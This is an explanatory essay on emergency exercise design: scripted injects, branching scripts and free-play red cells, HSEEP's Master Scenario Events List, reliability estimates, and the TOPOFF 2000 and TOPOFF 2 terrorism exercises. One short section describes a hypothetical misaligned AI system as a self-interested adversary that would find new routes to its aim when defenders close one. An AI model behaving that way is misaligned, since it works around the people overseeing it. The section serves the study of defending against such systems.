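# Scripted injects and adaptive adversaries in emergency exercises

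## Scripts, surprise and adaptation in emergency exercises

An emergency exercise is a rehearsal for an event such as a flood, a chemical spill, a terrorist attack or a break-in to a computer network. The people who would deal with the real event work through an invented one, while others run the scenario and take notes. In the United States the common reference is the *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020), the federal doctrine for designing, running and evaluating exercises, which the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) reviews every six years or as needed. Under that doctrine an exercise is an event or activity, "delivered through discussion or action", used to develop, assess or validate plans, policies, procedures and capabilities. The programme was still running in June 2026, when the Federal Register's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026)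 invited comment on its documentation. Other countries emphasise different purposes. Among the national definitions that Fraunhofer, the German research organisation, has collected, Canada's centres on testing an emergency plan and Portugal's on training an organisation and improving its performance.

### What exercises are for

*Preparedness Exercises 2.0* (Jackson and McKay, 2011) lists five purposes that recur in the literature: planning for a particular kind of incident, getting agencies used to working together, educating the public, training staff, and evaluating how ready an organisation is. Exercises are expensive, so sponsors often want one exercise to serve several purposes, but these purposes conflict.

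For example, an intruder might use a password stolen from a maintenance contractor to get into the computer network that controls a town water utility's pumps and chlorine dosing. A trainer who wants new operators to recognise a break-in will present this story slowly, with nothing to distract them from the one alarm that matters. A planner who wants to test the utility's emergency plan needs a story that involves every part of the plan. Both versions are of limited help in judging whether the utility would cope with a real intruder, because real alarms arrive mixed with false ones and a real intruder has no reason to trigger every part of the plan.

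Jackson and McKay write that completing an exercise demonstrates something about preparedness, but that often nobody can say how much, or exactly what. They propose borrowing from engineering and estimating a response system's reliability, meaning the probability that it will deliver a given level of capability at a future incident. Suppose a county plans to feed 1,000 evacuees for a week. Poor coordination between agencies might cut that to 900, and several failures together might cut it to 600. To estimate the plan's reliability, an analyst needs to know how likely each failure is and how much it would reduce capability.

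An exercise can supply one of those numbers without the other. If the script has the radios break down at ten o'clock, observers learn what the players do without radios, but not how often radios break down, since the breakdown was planned. Exercises that push an organisation past its planned capacity have a related problem. They expose weak points quickly, but the analyst then has to work out whether the same points would fail on an ordinary bad day. Jackson and McKay do not take this as a reason to avoid either kind of exercise. Engineers routinely break components on purpose, and they know what they can and cannot learn from the test.

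### Talking it through and acting it out

HSEEP divides exercises into discussion-based and operations-based types. Discussion-based exercises include seminars, workshops, games and tabletop exercises. In a tabletop exercise, the best-known form, a facilitator presents a scenario and the participants discuss how they would respond. In operations-based exercises, people respond in real time. A drill covers a single function. In a functional exercise, managers and their staff make real decisions, but the movement of crews and equipment is usually simulated. A full-scale exercise deploys the crews and equipment.

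Some failures can occur in a functional exercise but not in a tabletop. At a tabletop, the utility's manager says, "We would disable the contractor's account," and the discussion moves on, but in a functional exercise somebody has to find out who can disable it and whether that person answers the phone at two in the morning. Jackson and McKay note that in emergency response, no vehicle can break down if none are on the road, and a tidy tabletop scenario easily leaves out the confused information that misleads commanders in real incidents. Organisers can learn almost nothing about the organisation from the absence of such failures, because it reflects the design of the exercise.

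Both families need roughly the same roles. Players do, or talk about, their normal jobs, and the organisers want to practise or test their response. Control staff run the exercise by delivering events, keeping up the pace and speaking for organisations that are not taking part. Evaluators with expertise in the field watch and collect data. The red cell plays the adversary. A flood exercise needs no red cell, and the HSEEP glossary has no entry for the term. If an exercise has a human adversary but no red cell, the adversary's moves come from the control staff and their written material.

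### Three ways to produce the adversary's next move

The time on the exercise clock is *t*, and the adversary's action at that time is *b*(*t*). The designs differ in what *b*(*t*) depends on.

In a **script** it depends on the clock alone:

*b*(*t*) = *S*(*t*)

*S* is a timeline that the planners finished before the exercise began. In US practice that timeline is the Master Scenario Events List (MSEL).

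In a **branching script** it depends on the clock and on which of several anticipated things the players have done:

*b*(*t*) = *B*(*t*, *x*)

Here *x* is an entry in a finite list of player actions, and *B* is a table the planners filled in beforehand. Control staff look up the row for *x* and deliver what it contains.

In **free play** an agent with a goal chooses the move:

*b*(*t*) = *P*(*G*, *H*(*t*))

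*G* is the goal, and *H*(*t*) is the history of everything both sides have done before *t*. A red cell normally sees only part of this history, as a real intruder would. *P* is the judgement of whoever plays the adversary, within the rules of the exercise. Wargames are the familiar case. In a 2007 definition by the wargaming specialist Peter Perla, reproduced by the Naval Postgraduate School, the flow of events "shapes and is shaped by" the players' decisions.

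At the water utility, the intruder wants to change the chlorine dose unnoticed. It is hour 2, and the next move is at hour 3.

| What the players do at hour 2 | Script | Branching script | Free play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The dose changes | The dose changes | The red cell changes the dose, or waits for the night shift |
| Disable the contractor's account | The dose changes | The intruder comes back through an engineer's account | The red cell tries the engineer's account, rings the help desk posing as the contractor, or lies low |
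| Disconnect all remote access and run the plant by hand | The dose changes | The table has no row for this | The red cell looks for someone inside the building, or gives up |

The main difficulty is in the script column. If the players have cut off the intruder's access but the script still calls for the dose to change, control staff must either invent an explanation on the spot, such as a second account that nobody had mentioned, or drop the event and whatever it was meant to test. The branching script can handle the second row but not the third. A controller who then makes up a sensible response for the intruder has moved to free play, perhaps without noticing, and is now acting as the adversary.

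In the free-play column, the choice can also depend on something that happened much earlier. If the help desk reset a password at hour 1 without checking who was calling, a red cell that remembers this will call again. The script and the table can reflect that lapse only if a planner foresaw it.

Deciding whether an intruder's move works, which exercise staff call adjudication, is separate from choosing the move. Staff may adjudicate by rule, dice, computer model or expert judgement. In games, HSEEP allows the consequences of player actions to be "either pre-scripted or decided dynamically". A red cell may therefore be free to choose its moves even when their results are fixed in advance.

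Computer scientists who study learning against an opponent draw nearly the same lines. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes an oblivious adversary, which ignores what the player does, from an adaptive one, which can react. Its example of an oblivious adversary is the weather. A hurricane does not change course because the county has opened its shelters, so a timeline that depends only on the clock does not misrepresent how the hazard behaves. Adversaries with bounded memory fall between the two, reacting only to the player's last *m* actions. A fixed script corresponds to *m* = 0, and a branching script usually corresponds to a small *m*.

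In principle, an adversary whose moves are written down beforehand can still be fully adaptive, because a branching script with enough branches would be as responsive as any red cell. In *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) let the adversary prepare everything before the first round, and it loses no power because it prepares a reply to every possible history. Real scripts use tables with only a handful of rows, which is far too few to do the same. If the players at the utility have five options each hour, an eight-hour exercise has 5⁸ = 390,625 possible sequences of player actions, not counting options the planners did not think of.

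### Surprise and adaptation

Surprise and adaptation can each occur without the other, though they are easy to confuse. An event surprises the players if they did not expect it, given what they knew. An adversary adapts if it would have made a different move had the players acted differently.

The scripted version of the water exercise could surprise players at hour 4 by revealing that the intruder has a second way in, through a laptop in the pump house. But the exercise would not be adapting to them, because the laptop would appear at hour 4 whether they had spent the morning searching the pump house or done nothing. The surprise also works only once, since a shift that repeats the exercise the following spring will know to check the pump house before hour 4.

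An adversary can adapt without surprising anyone. For example, a red cell might move to the next working account on an alphabetical list whenever the players close one. Its every move depends on what the players have just closed, but after two rounds they have seen the pattern, so they set an alarm on the third account and wait. Competent opponents can be predictable too. If only one route into the plant remains, both sides know the intruder will try it.

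Organisers can surprise players without changing the adversary's moves by withholding the date of the exercise, the scenario, or both. Free play does not guarantee adaptation, because a red cell that is fully free to react may still spend the day following a plan it made that morning.

The distinction has a consequence for evaluators. After an exercise they want to know whether the players could have done better, and the natural method is to go through the log and ask at each decision what another choice would have achieved. Against a script this works, because the adversary's moves would have been the same. Against an adversary that adapts, the evaluator has to choose between two comparisons. Let *a* be what the players did and *a′* the best alternative course of action:

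regret = loss(*a*, replies to *a*) − loss(*a′*, replies to *a*)

policy regret = loss(*a*, replies to *a*) − loss(*a′*, replies to *a′*)

The first formula is the standard measure in the field. Arora, Dekel and Tewari point out that, against an adaptive adversary, it describes an impossible situation in which the player does one thing while the adversary reacts to another. They replace it with policy regret, which compares what happened with what would have happened if the adversary had been responding to the alternative all along.

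The gap between the two can be arbitrarily large. In the proof, the adversary looks only at the player's first action. If that action was wrong, the player loses 1 in every later round, whatever they do; otherwise they lose nothing. A player who makes the wrong opening move with probability *p* can expect to lose about *pT* over *T* rounds. Ordinary regret is still zero because it holds the adversary's replies fixed, and no other action would then have reduced the loss in any round.

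At the water utility, the wrong opening move might be an email to all staff announcing the break-in. The intruder is reading the mail and spends the next ten minutes setting up other ways back in. Every hour after that goes badly, but an evaluator who reviews the log with the intruder's moves held fixed finds that the players handled each hour as well as anyone could. The evaluator can see that the email was the mistake only by asking what the intruder would have done without it. A live red cell can answer that question afterwards, though only from recollection and guesswork. Arora, Dekel and Tewari show that a learner can overcome an adversary with a bounded memory by holding each action long enough for the adversary's reaction to settle and then comparing the results. This takes many rounds, and an emergency exercise is usually run only once.

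### An AI system as the adversary

A misaligned AI system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. People who worry about such systems tend to think of them as adaptive adversaries because the systems pursue aims. Software with an ordinary fault, such as a program that misreads the chlorine sensor, keeps making the same error whatever the operators do, just as the weather does not respond to them. But a system that works towards an aim over many steps, checking the result of each before it takes the next, can detect that the operators have closed an account. If another route leads to the same aim, the system has as much reason to take it as a human intruder would.

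None of this requires malice. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues distinguish an opponent that sets out to hurt the player from one that only seeks to do well for itself, and they regard the self-interested opponent as the more reasonable model of many practical settings. A misaligned system would more likely be self-interested, with the defenders in its way. The reasoning so far concerns what a capable, goal-directed system would do. The intrusion at the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 provides some evidence of how far existing AI agents behave like this.

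Governments, armed forces, companies and researchers have run exercises against imagined terrorists, enemy fleets, hackers and, more recently, AI systems. What an exercise could show about the defenders is limited by who or what chose the adversary's moves, whether a person, a table or a model, and by how much information about the defenders' latest actions went into each choice. The same factors limit how much of the result would apply to a rehearsal against a misaligned AI system.

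## The Master Scenario Events List in US exercise doctrine

American planners still appear to work from the January 2020 edition of *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)*, which replaced the 2013 edition. FEMA released it on 5 February 2020 (*NIMS Alert 03-20*, 2020). A six-yearly review would fall in 2026, but no successor seems to have appeared. In its June 2026 Federal Register notice, FEMA asked only to keep using its existing forms. It expects about 253 state, local and tribal governments a year to report exercise results and priorities on them. FEMA's *New Courses Added for FY 2026* lists a two-day course on exercise control and simulation that still teaches HSEEP.

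### What goes into the list

HSEEP defines the MSEL as a "chronological timeline of expected actions and scripted events". Controllers deliver the scripted events to prompt players to act, and the list is meant to ensure that every event needed to meet the exercise's objectives happens. The MSEL is used in operations-based exercises, while the facilitator of a tabletop works from a situation manual and a discussion guide. In functional exercises, controllers also use the list to keep player activity "within predefined boundaries".

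The list contains three types of event. An inject is something control staff introduce to a player on behalf of a person or organisation that is not playing. An expected action is something the planners think a player will do, although it is listed and timed alongside the scripted events. A contingency inject is a message that control staff deliver only if a key expected action does not happen, so that the players get another chance to meet the objective. For large exercises, planners may also draw up a "procedural flow", which contains only the expected actions.

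HSEEP offers little help with writing an MSEL. In *Steps in writing an effective Master Scenario Events List*, Renger, Wakelee and colleagues (2009) called the MSEL the "exercise blueprint" and were surprised at how little guidance existed on creating a good one. They proposed a set of steps and worked through them on a real exercise. The 2020 edition of HSEEP still gives the list little more than a page. According to Renger and colleagues, injects have to test the objectives and keep play continuous. Continuous play suits a flood better than an intruder, because a patient intruder might do nothing for three hours and a planner who must keep forty people busy can't allow that.

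### One inject from the planning meeting to the evaluator's note

The water utility can serve as an example again. The exercise that follows is an illustration; nobody has run it.

HSEEP describes five planning meetings, though not every exercise needs all of them, and the MSEL has one to itself. Planners from each participating organisation attend. Typically they do not play, since they know what is coming, but in a small organisation the same people may do both if they keep the secret. (Critics of the early national terrorism exercises complained that players knew too much beforehand.)

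The planners start from an objective and work backwards. HSEEP's sample objective requires the staff of a fictional Central City to send out a public alert within 15 minutes of learning of a chemical spill, following a named annex of their emergency plan. The utility's planners follow the same pattern and require the head of IT to cut off a compromised account within 20 minutes of the first warning. They then ask what would prompt a real head of IT to do that and choose a telephone call from the contractor. At the meeting they agree who the message comes from, who receives it, what that person should do and by when, and what to send if that person does not act.

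HSEEP specifies ten fields for each entry. In the long format, which also includes the script for actors and simulators, the call might look like this.

| Field | Entry (illustration) |
|---|---|
| Event number | 1 |
| Scenario time | 09:00 |
| Event type | Inject |
| Inject mode | Telephone |
| From | Maintenance contractor |
| To | Head of IT at the utility |
| Message | "Somebody stole a laptop from one of our vans on Saturday. Your remote password was saved on it." |
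| Expected response | Disable the contractor's account and tell the plant supervisor by 09:20 |
| Objective | 1: cut off a compromised account within 20 minutes |
| Notes | The caller does not know whether the laptop was locked. Record the time of each step. |

The list is approved at the last planning meeting, after which HSEEP allows no major changes to the exercise's design, scope or supporting documents. The planning team therefore settles the intruder's moves before the exercise begins.

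On the day of the exercise, the lead controller oversees the whole event and manages the control staff. The head of the planning team often takes this job, so the person who supervised the script also supervises its delivery. The MSEL manager makes sure injects go out on time and decides whether to release contingency injects. At 09:00, the MSEL manager signals a SimCell controller, who phones the head of IT and plays the contractor. A venue controller reports what happens in the utility's offices and may prompt players if play stalls.

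The head of IT might ask something the script does not cover, such as whether the thief took anything else. The ground truth advisor, who keeps the scenario's facts consistent, supplies an answer so that a second caller an hour later does not contradict the first.

An evaluator sits near the head of IT with an exercise evaluation guide, a form that lists the tasks to look for and the standard for each. At 09:12 the evaluator writes that the head of IT has disabled the account and told the supervisor. Afterwards the evaluation team compares what happened with the utility's plans, looks for the cause of any difference, and sorts its observations into strengths and areas for improvement.

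None of these posts is set aside for the adversary. A SimCell controller could speak for the intruder, since the post covers anyone not taking part, but would follow the script. The only choice about the scenario that HSEEP expressly allows during play is the MSEL manager's decision whether to send a contingency inject.

### The same list run twice

In the short format, each event takes one row of a spreadsheet, which control staff can project on a wall. The complete illustrative list has six rows and two further objectives. Objective 2 requires the plant operator to stop a chlorine overdose and report it to the county within 15 minutes, and objective 3 requires the county and the utility to issue a joint public warning within 30 minutes of the first complaint.

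| No. | Time | Type | Who | Event (illustration) | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00 | Inject | Contractor to head of IT, by telephone | A thief has a laptop with the utility's remote password on it | 1 |
| 2 | 09:20 | Expected action | Head of IT | Disables the contractor's account and tells the plant supervisor | 1 |
| 3 | 09:25 | Contingency inject | State cyber-security office to head of IT, by telephone | "Somebody abroad is logged in as your contractor. Is that account still live?" | 1 |
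| 4 | 10:00 | Inject | Venue controller to plant operator, on a printed screen | The chlorine dose is four times the set level | 2 |
| 5 | 10:15 | Expected action | Plant operator | Switches dosing to manual and reports the overdose to the county | 2 |
| 6 | 10:45 | Inject | Hospital to county emergency manager, by telephone | The tap water smells of bleach. Can the hospital use it for dialysis? | 3 |

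The planners have foreseen that the overdose scripted for 10:00 would not make sense if the players had already closed the compromised account. Their ground truth therefore says that the intruder used the stolen password on Sunday to create a second account. The overdose is now plausible even if the players close the first account, as the planners expect, but only because the planners have made sure that closing it achieves nothing.

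In the first run, the players follow the plan. The head of IT disables the account at 09:12, eight minutes before the time on the list. Under HSEEP, controllers and evaluators note the time and do not interrupt play. The MSEL manager skips the state office's call because it isn't needed. The operator sees the overdose at 10:00, switches to manual and calls the county, and the hospital's call leads to a public warning at 11:05. The team has tested all three objectives.

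The exercise would also have changed little if the head of IT had written the contractor's message on a sticky note, gone into a meeting and forgotten it. The state office would have called at 09:25 as a contingency inject, the head of IT would have closed the account, and the 10:00 event would have gone ahead as before. But a real intruder would not have provided that call, so the evaluator would need to record that the account stayed open until the state office rang. A report that mentioned only the closure would make a missed objective look like one that was met late.

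In the second run, the head of IT has a better idea and calls the plant at 09:08. She asks the operator to unplug the link between the office network and the dosing equipment and to run the plant by hand. She leaves the contractor's account open so she can record everything the intruder does with it, which might well lead her to the second account.

At 09:25 the expected action has not happened, so the condition for the contingency inject is met. If the MSEL manager releases it, a state official calls to ask whether the account is still live. The player can explain why it is, but many people in her position would take the question as an instruction and close the account. The planners meant the call to help a player who had forgotten a step, but here it pushes someone who has thought ahead back onto the script. An alert MSEL manager could withhold it. The planners could also have reduced the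 risk by having the official call only if an outsider can still reach the dosing equipment, which would tie the call to the purpose of the expected action instead of the action itself. That works only where they can state the purpose in advance.

No contingency inject can help at 10:00. The venue controller has a printed screen showing that the intruder has quadrupled the dose, but the operator is running the plant by hand. Handing over the printout would contradict the ground truth. Dropping it would leave objective 2 untested and remove the hospital's call, so the county emergency manager would have attended for nothing. Control staff could keep the overdose and change its cause to a stuck valve. This is probably the most tempting choice because it saves both remaining objectives and the rest of the timetable, but it would mean that the best decision anyone made that morning had no effect.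 HSEEP's instructions for the MSEL cover expected actions that happen early or not at all, but not useful actions that nobody listed.

The evaluator also has trouble, because the guide lists disabling the contractor's account within 20 minutes as a task and the head of IT has not done it. HSEEP lets evaluators record as a strength any activity that brought better results than anyone could have expected. But if control staff have supplied the overdose anyway, the log contains no better result. It lists a missed task, an overdose at 10:00 and a public warning, much as it would if the head of IT had done nothing.

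### Why planners write scripts

The list keeps an exercise on course when players are hard to predict. In a computer science thesis, *Interactive Graphical Timelines as Collaborative Scenario Management Tools*, Riddle (2008) observed that some training simulations turn into cycles of stimulus and response that depend heavily on "unpredictable human judgments". If a planner could foresee each key decision nine times out of ten, and every event depended on the previous decision going as foreseen, a chain of twenty decisions would reach its end about 12 per cent of the time (0.9²⁰). Scheduling events by the clock solves this, because the hospital rings at 10:45 whatever the plant operator did at 10:15. But events that don't change with players' decisions also cause the trouble in the second run, so a planner can't fix that without losing some of the benefit.

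That benefit goes first to the organisations that have sent people. In an extent-of-play agreement, an organisation states in writing how far it will take part. A hospital that has released a dozen staff for the day wants to be sure that its part of the scenario will come up. In a freely played exercise, the head of IT might shut the intruder out by half past nine, before the hospital's part had come up.

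Scripts also reduce the number of evaluators an exercise needs. HSEEP acknowledges that watching several places at once takes a lot of people, and where staff are short, one person may have to be both controller and evaluator. An evaluator who has the list knows to be beside the plant operator at 10:00 with the right form. If the overdose could happen at any hour at any of three plants, the organisers need observers at all three all day to be sure of seeing it.

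An exercise held at several sites needs a common clock. Each site may have its own control cell, which reports to a master control cell. If the hospital's controllers start their part twenty minutes before the plant's, the county will hear complaints about an overdose before it occurs in the scenario. For exercises involving classified information, HSEEP calls for separate classified and unclassified control cells with a security barrier between them, across which improvising would be slow at best.

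Full-scale exercises also raise safety concerns. Real ambulances drive on real roads, site security staff may carry loaded weapons, and volunteers lie on the ground pretending to be casualties. One controller releases vehicles from an assembly area on the planning team's timeline, while medical staff outside the exercise stand by to treat real injuries. Controllers who know when the vehicles will arrive can keep the volunteers out of their way. A red cell free to choose when and where to act would need firm limits before it could be allowed near the volunteers.

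These are good reasons, especially when the organisers want to train people or check that a plan works as written. The script is less helpful for finding out how the utility would cope with a real emergency. Each entry is supposed to serve a named objective, so a false alarm or a misdirected email has no obvious place in the list. An earlier version of HSEEP, which Jackson and McKay quote, did raise the question of "white noise" and left the planning team to agree how much to include.

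### What one completed scenario shows about the next incident

If the utility meets every objective in the first run, the town will want to know what that implies for a different intruder, or for a burst main in January. Jackson and McKay answer that one exercise is essentially one observation of a system whose parts fail some of the time.

Jackson and McKay base their estimate of reliability on two engineering techniques, fault tree analysis and failure mode, effects and criticality analysis. The analyst maps the response as a set of connected parts, such as gathering information, allocating crews and dispatching them, and lists the failure modes of each part, which are the observable ways it can break down. Jackson and McKay look for these in four classes: planning and organisation, equipment and technology, staff shortages and human error, and external causes. The analyst then estimates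 the likelihood and consequences of each failure mode.

A failure tree collects the ways in which one part can fail, with arrows coming in from other parts that it depends on. Jackson and McKay drew more than twenty such trees to describe one realistic response system. Their published example concerns communications between crews at the scene and the incident commander. A small illustrative tree for the water utility could begin with the failure "the county does not hear about the overdose in time" and branch like this:

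- The emergency plan gives a telephone number that the county no longer uses.
- The plant's telephones run over the network that somebody has just unplugged.
- The operator takes the alarm for a faulty sensor.
- A storm has brought down the lines.
- From another tree: no alarm sounded, because the intruder had also altered the reading.

MSEL writers can use the tree to decide which injects to write. To test the second branch, a planner adds a row at 10:01 in which the telephones go dead, and the evaluator times how long the operator takes to find another way to reach the county. As with the scripted radio failure, evaluators learn how the staff cope with the loss but not how often it happens. Since they know when the failure is coming, they can be ready to measure its effects. Jackson and McKay also recommend failure trees as a common language for agencies that disagree about what to exercise.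 A hospital and a utility, for example, can debate which branches to test instead of which disaster to stage.

A tree can also help in interpreting an exercise's results. In one example, responders handle hazardous materials badly in a chemical-weapons exercise. If the trouble began in communications, the agencies don't have to run another hazardous-materials exercise, though that would be the natural conclusion. A different kind of exercise would test the same weakness and also let them practise for another incident, because the same failure can occur in scenarios that have little in common. A drill that tests only one function needs more care, because it leaves out failures that would start elsewhere in the system and affect that function.

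To assess the whole system's reliability, the analyst has to combine the failures. Jackson and McKay give no probabilities for the failures in their example of a county planning to feed 1,000 evacuees. Suppose that coordination breaks down in 30 per cent of incidents, that a storage site is damaged in 10 per cent, reducing capacity by 300 meals a day, and that the two failures are independent.

| What fails | People fed | Chance (assumed) |
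|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 | 0.7 × 0.9 = 63% |
| Coordination | 900 | 0.3 × 0.9 = 27% |
| Storage site | 700 | 0.7 × 0.1 = 7% |
| Both | 600 | 0.3 × 0.1 = 3% |

A reliability curve plots the chance of success against the size of the incident. The county here is certain to cope with up to 600 evacuees. The chance falls to 97 per cent for 601 to 700 evacuees, 90 per cent for 701 to 900 and 63 per cent for 901 to 1,000, and beyond that it is zero. A perfectly reliable county would stay at 100 per cent up to 1,000 evacuees and then drop to zero. Real systems have too many failure modes for a four-row table, so Jackson and McKay simulate many incidents on a computer, drawing the failures at random each time, and plot the curve from the results.

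They use the area under the curve as a single measure of preparedness and compare improvements by how much area each adds for its cost. In this example the area is 940, the average number of people the county could feed. Fixing the coordination problem and protecting the storage site would each raise it to 970, so the area doesn't show that the two repairs help in different incidents. With 1,000 evacuees, the county has a 90 per cent chance of success with better coordination and 70 per cent with a protected storage site. With 800 evacuees, it has a 90 per cent chance with better coordination and 100 per cent with a protected site.

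By the same numbers, a single success proves little. If the organisers run a realistic exercise and leave the failures to chance, there is a 63 per cent probability that nothing goes wrong and the county looks perfectly reliable. The county would have to run nine exercises to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the coordination problem at least once, and 29 to have the same chance of seeing damage to the storage site. No county will pay for that many, so Jackson and McKay rely on a whole programme of exercises, together with experience from real incidents, and add up the evidence by failure mode.

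The calculation assumes that failures happen by accident at a steady rate, which is reasonable for worn-out radios and winter storms but not for an adversary, who chooses which failure to cause. The 3 per cent chance of both failures comes from multiplying two independent probabilities, but a saboteur who wanted the evacuees to go hungry would try to cause both. If the county then protected its storage site, the saboteur might target the delivery lorries instead, and an estimate based on past incidents would be out of date as soon as the work was finished. Exercises can still show the effects of each failure, since a county that has lost its storage site and its coordination can feed 600 people whether the cause was accident or sabotage. The probabilities have to come from another source, such as a red cell that studies the county's defences and picks a target. In a 2005 manual, federal planners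 did write MSELs for an adversary that reacts.

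## TOPOFF 2000 and TOPOFF 2: no-notice and announced exercises

Federal planners tried hiding the list of injects from players before they wrote lists for an adversary that reacts. In 1998 Congress called for a national terrorism exercise involving senior officials as well as fire crews and hospitals. It was named TOPOFF, for "top officials". The Department of Justice and FEMA ran the first, TOPOFF 2000, which they described as a no-notice exercise. Three years later the new Department of Homeland Security and the State Department ran TOPOFF 2, and the players knew the date, the cities and the kinds of attack beforehand. Both exercises included an outbreak of pneumonic plague, a lung infection that spreads from person to person, so they allow a rough comparison of the same emergency with and without warning.

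| | TOPOFF 2000 | TOPOFF 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Play | 20–24 May 2000 | 12–16 May 2003 |
| Simulated attacks | Plague in Denver; a van bomb with mustard gas in Portsmouth, New Hampshire; two radioactive bombs near Washington, in a linked exercise | A radioactive "dirty bomb" in Seattle; plague in and around Chicago |
| People | 2,600 in Portsmouth by the first evening | About 8,500 in total |
| Cost | $983,000 in federal money for Portsmouth | About $16 million in total |
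| Notice | The host cities and a ten-day window | The date, the cities and the main events |
| Control | A master control cell, controllers at each site and a mock television channel | A 200-page script with more than 800 events, and a mock television channel |

The totals for TOPOFF 2 are press figures that CIDRAP News' *Multistate exercise tests response to biological, radiological attacks* (2003) credited to the Associated Press. The totals for TOPOFF 2000 cover only Portsmouth and come from American City & County's *Drill tests response to terrorism*. Westword's *A Plague on All Your Houses* reported that both the budget and the scenario were secret in Denver.

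### Denver and Portsmouth in 2000

In the scenario, terrorists released plague bacteria at Denver's performing arts centre on Wednesday 17 May. Plague takes two or three days to cause symptoms, so the exercise began that Saturday, when people with flu-like symptoms started arriving at hospitals. Hoffman and Norton (2000), in *Lessons learned from a full-scale bioterrorism exercise*, described the next three days from inside Colorado's health department, where Richard Hoffman was state epidemiologist. The department's staff investigated information supplied by controllers and other agencies. They read mock medical records, interviewed patients and packed mock antibiotics. By the end of the first day, 16 hospitals had reported 783 cases and 123 deaths, although only three of those hospitals were taking part in the exercise. By the end of the third day there were 3,700 cases and 950 deaths.

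The hospitals had too few empty rooms to isolate plague patients, and the department had too few trained people to trace their contacts. The state therefore ordered the two million people in metropolitan Denver to stay at home, though some had essential jobs and all would need food within days. The governor's emergency committee disagreed over whether to give antibiotics only to close contacts or also to health workers, police and their families. Agencies made decisions through conference calls, which became inefficient because so many people joined.

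Hardly any of this depended on surprise. A health department that knew the date and the disease would still have run out of isolation rooms. Hoffman and Norton say the difficulty was keeping track of the outbreak at 22 hospitals, not detecting it. Surprise mattered more to the people who met the first patients. According to Relias Media's *Lack of preparation for bioterrorism puts health workers at risk*, late recognition led to deaths in the simulated outbreak, and dozens of health workers caught plague from patients. Government Executive's *Critics question value of huge homeland security exercise* (2003) reports that rescue teams also took the disease home.

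In the Portsmouth exercise, the van exploded at the Port Authority as runners gathered for a road race. Firefighters found 200 people contaminated with mustard gas, 51 of them dead, and several rescuers became contaminated too. The fire chief, Ricky Plummer, told American City & County that the radio frequencies were so overloaded that crews couldn't communicate, and that hospitals did not always know how many casualties were coming.

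*Exercise TOPOFF 2000 and National Capital Region (NCR) After-Action Report* (2001), by the National Response Team, a group of 16 federal agencies that deal with oil and chemical spills, describes more problems. Portsmouth had three command centres, which had trouble reaching one another. The Coast Guard asked for a Marine Corps unit that handles chemical and biological attacks, but the Defense Department refused because, once the president had declared an emergency, the request should have come through FEMA. The unit's deployment was delayed by almost 24 hours. Surprise probably contributed to the rescuers' contamination, but the radios, the command centres and the dispute over who should request the Marine unit would have caused trouble on an announced date too.

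### Who was surprised in 2000

Portsmouth had known since September 1999 that it would host a simulated attack. Plummer lined up more than 40 sources of help from towns in three states, telling them that he might need a fire engine or an ambulance but couldn't say when. He also arranged cover for his own fire department. American City & County reports that organisers withheld the exact date from both cities so that crews would respond as they would in real life.

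The organisers had suggested a probable weekend and some possible germs to Denver's health department, which spent about eight weeks getting ready. It recruited 25 people to disaster teams, filled seats on the governor's emergency committee and fitted out a command centre with telephones, computers and televisions. Hoffman told Westword that he expected anthrax or bubonic plague. Denver's emergency agencies had also worked through an anthrax attack at a tabletop exercise the previous June. The cities knew where the exercise would take place, and Denver had a fair idea of what the threat would be, although Government Executive later wrote that players in 2000 had known neither.

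Some federal staff knew the plot because the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Coast Guard had each supplied "trusted agents" to help plan the exercise. Many federal response teams were already in position when the attacks began, and the EPA complained that their quick arrival made its own local staff look less important than they would be in a real spill. The federal operations centre near Washington opened hours before the first bomb went off.

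"No-notice" meant that the people on shift did not know the day, hour, exact pathogen or building in advance. The month and host cities were already known, and planners from some of the agencies had helped write the scenario.

Control staff still had to manage the players despite the secrecy. The organisers wanted players' decisions to drive events in TOPOFF 2000, but they had also planned for certain things to happen. For example, they expected someone to notify the National Response Team, and when nobody did, a controller prompted the call, much as a contingency inject would. The presidential emergency declaration came earlier than the scenario allowed for, which cut short the phase in which the team's agencies had hoped to practise.

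### What players knew in 2003

The Department of Homeland Security's *TOPOFF 2* (2003) announced the start time and both cities a week ahead. Seattle's mayor told reporters where the bomb would go off. Players had already attended seminars on dirty bombs, bioterrorism and public information, and senior officials had attended a separate one. Government Executive reported that White House officials had decided in advance how they would respond, leaving stand-ins to follow those decisions during the exercise.

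Players did not know everything about the scenario. UPI's *Anti-terror exercise begins in 3 cities* (2003) reported that representatives of 121 agencies in a northern Virginia hotel fed scripted events, which planners called "stimuli", to their colleagues in the field. Seattle's responders did not know the type or amount of radioactive material in the bomb. Chicago's investigators knew the disease but had to establish it again by interviewing some of the 1,300 volunteer patients, while a controller made sure that diagnosis took a realistic amount of time. Police in Washington received unexpected reports of rioting near the White House.

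The planners called the players' responses to these withheld details "free play". The players could choose what they did, but the attackers' moves were scripted. The radioactive material was part of the ground truth and stayed the same however Seattle responded.

The public after-action summary, *Top Officials (TOPOFF) Exercise Series* (2003), still lists many failures. When Seattle and the surrounding county raised their local threat levels, officials elsewhere were unsure which level applied to them. Agencies collected radiation readings separately and struggled to give decision-makers consistent information. In Illinois, 64 hospitals relied on telephones and faxes to report their free beds. One location needed three amateur radio operators to stay in touch, and a mass fax could take two hours to send. Hospitals ran short of staff and isolation rooms, as Denver's had in TOPOFF 2000.

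In its lessons from TOPOFF 2, the National Response Team counted seven emergency operations centres, run by three counties, a city, a state, the FBI and FEMA, and found that they slowed decisions considerably. Northwest Public Health (2003) reported that Washington State's health department had too few staff for all the centres it was supposed to cover. The official summary repeated a sentence from the TOPOFF 2000 report about too many control centres and liaison staff, and added that TOPOFF 2 may have had even more. Knowing the scenario in advance did not help players with any of these problems.

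### The argument that warning spoils the test

"It's too big and too scripted," Frank Hoffman, a homeland-security consultant (not the Colorado epidemiologist), told Government Executive shortly before TOPOFF 2 began. He said the organisers had no tolerance for failure and would test nothing. Other critics concentrated on what the players knew. Lawrence Gostin of Georgetown University told VOA that the exercise lacked the surprise and panic of a real event. Their argument can be set out in three steps:

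1. Real attackers rely on surprise.
2. Players who know the scenario prepare for it.
3. Their performance therefore overstates how ready they are.

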